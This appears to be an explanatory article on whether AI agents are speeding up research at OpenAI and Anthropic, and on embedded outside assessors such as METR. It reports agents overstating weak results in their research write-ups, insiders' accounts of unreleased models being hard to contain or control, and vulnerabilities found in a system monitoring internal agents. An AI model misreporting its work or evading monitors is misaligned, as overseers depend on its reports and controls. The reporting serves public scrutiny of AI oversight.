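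Some of OpenAI's other measures relate more directly to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly. Agents also seem to be good at fixing problems with internal research systems. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with such problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal but fairly persuasive, because nobody was trying to measure AI's effect when attendance fell.

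OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it doesn't quantify the acceleration and expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity.

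### When models try to do the research themselves

Researchers can also give models a research problem and see how far they get. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

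*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) describes a more open-ended test, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had done the original research rejected both results.

These studies are good evidence that models can't yet replace AI researchers, but much weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because a model can write code and run experiments for researchers even if it can't invent a training method itself. METR itself reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

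The tests also cover only one training method and two research questions, and the companies had stronger models in use internally. Such tests are hard to repeat on newer models. Once a new method is public, later models may learn about it in training, so the test would partly measure memory instead of invention. Testers therefore need a steady supply of good unpublished ideas, most of which probably belong to the companies.

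The overstated write-ups are also a problem for the companies' own estimates. A researcher who supervises many agents can't check every experiment and has to rely partly on the agents' reports. If those reports make weak results look promising, the company will record more activity and its staff will feel more productive, even though the research is moving no faster.

### What embedded assessors can see

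In November, AI company employees told Axios that they feared their companies' strongest unreleased models, which almost nobody outside can examine. Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training. These anonymous accounts can't establish how capable or dangerous the models are, but they are consistent with METR's evidence that internal models have moved ahead of public ones, and they come from people with a financial interest in selling those models.

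Keeping a dangerous model away from most staff doesn't necessarily slow a company's research. When OpenAI tightened security on Astra in August, before its release, the computation allocated to training models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers made up for about 85 per cent of the drop by moving computation to other models. An assessor who looked only at the restricted model could have concluded that the company had slowed down.

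Assessors inside the companies can see such shifts. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and narrower publishing rights. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

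This kind of access has exposed problems that nobody could have found by testing a released model. In an earlier three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

The Anthropic assessment shows the limits of outside review. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal power to demand documents. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's contributions.

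Still, METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which conclusions depended on it. Readers of a company's own report usually can't tell what it has left out. Without METR, the public would not have learned that the August report's conclusions were less certain in the private version than in the public one.

METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. Publishing everything would therefore not settle how fast Anthropic is moving, but it would let other researchers challenge METR's interpretation. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full assessment without giving Anthropic's competitors the details.
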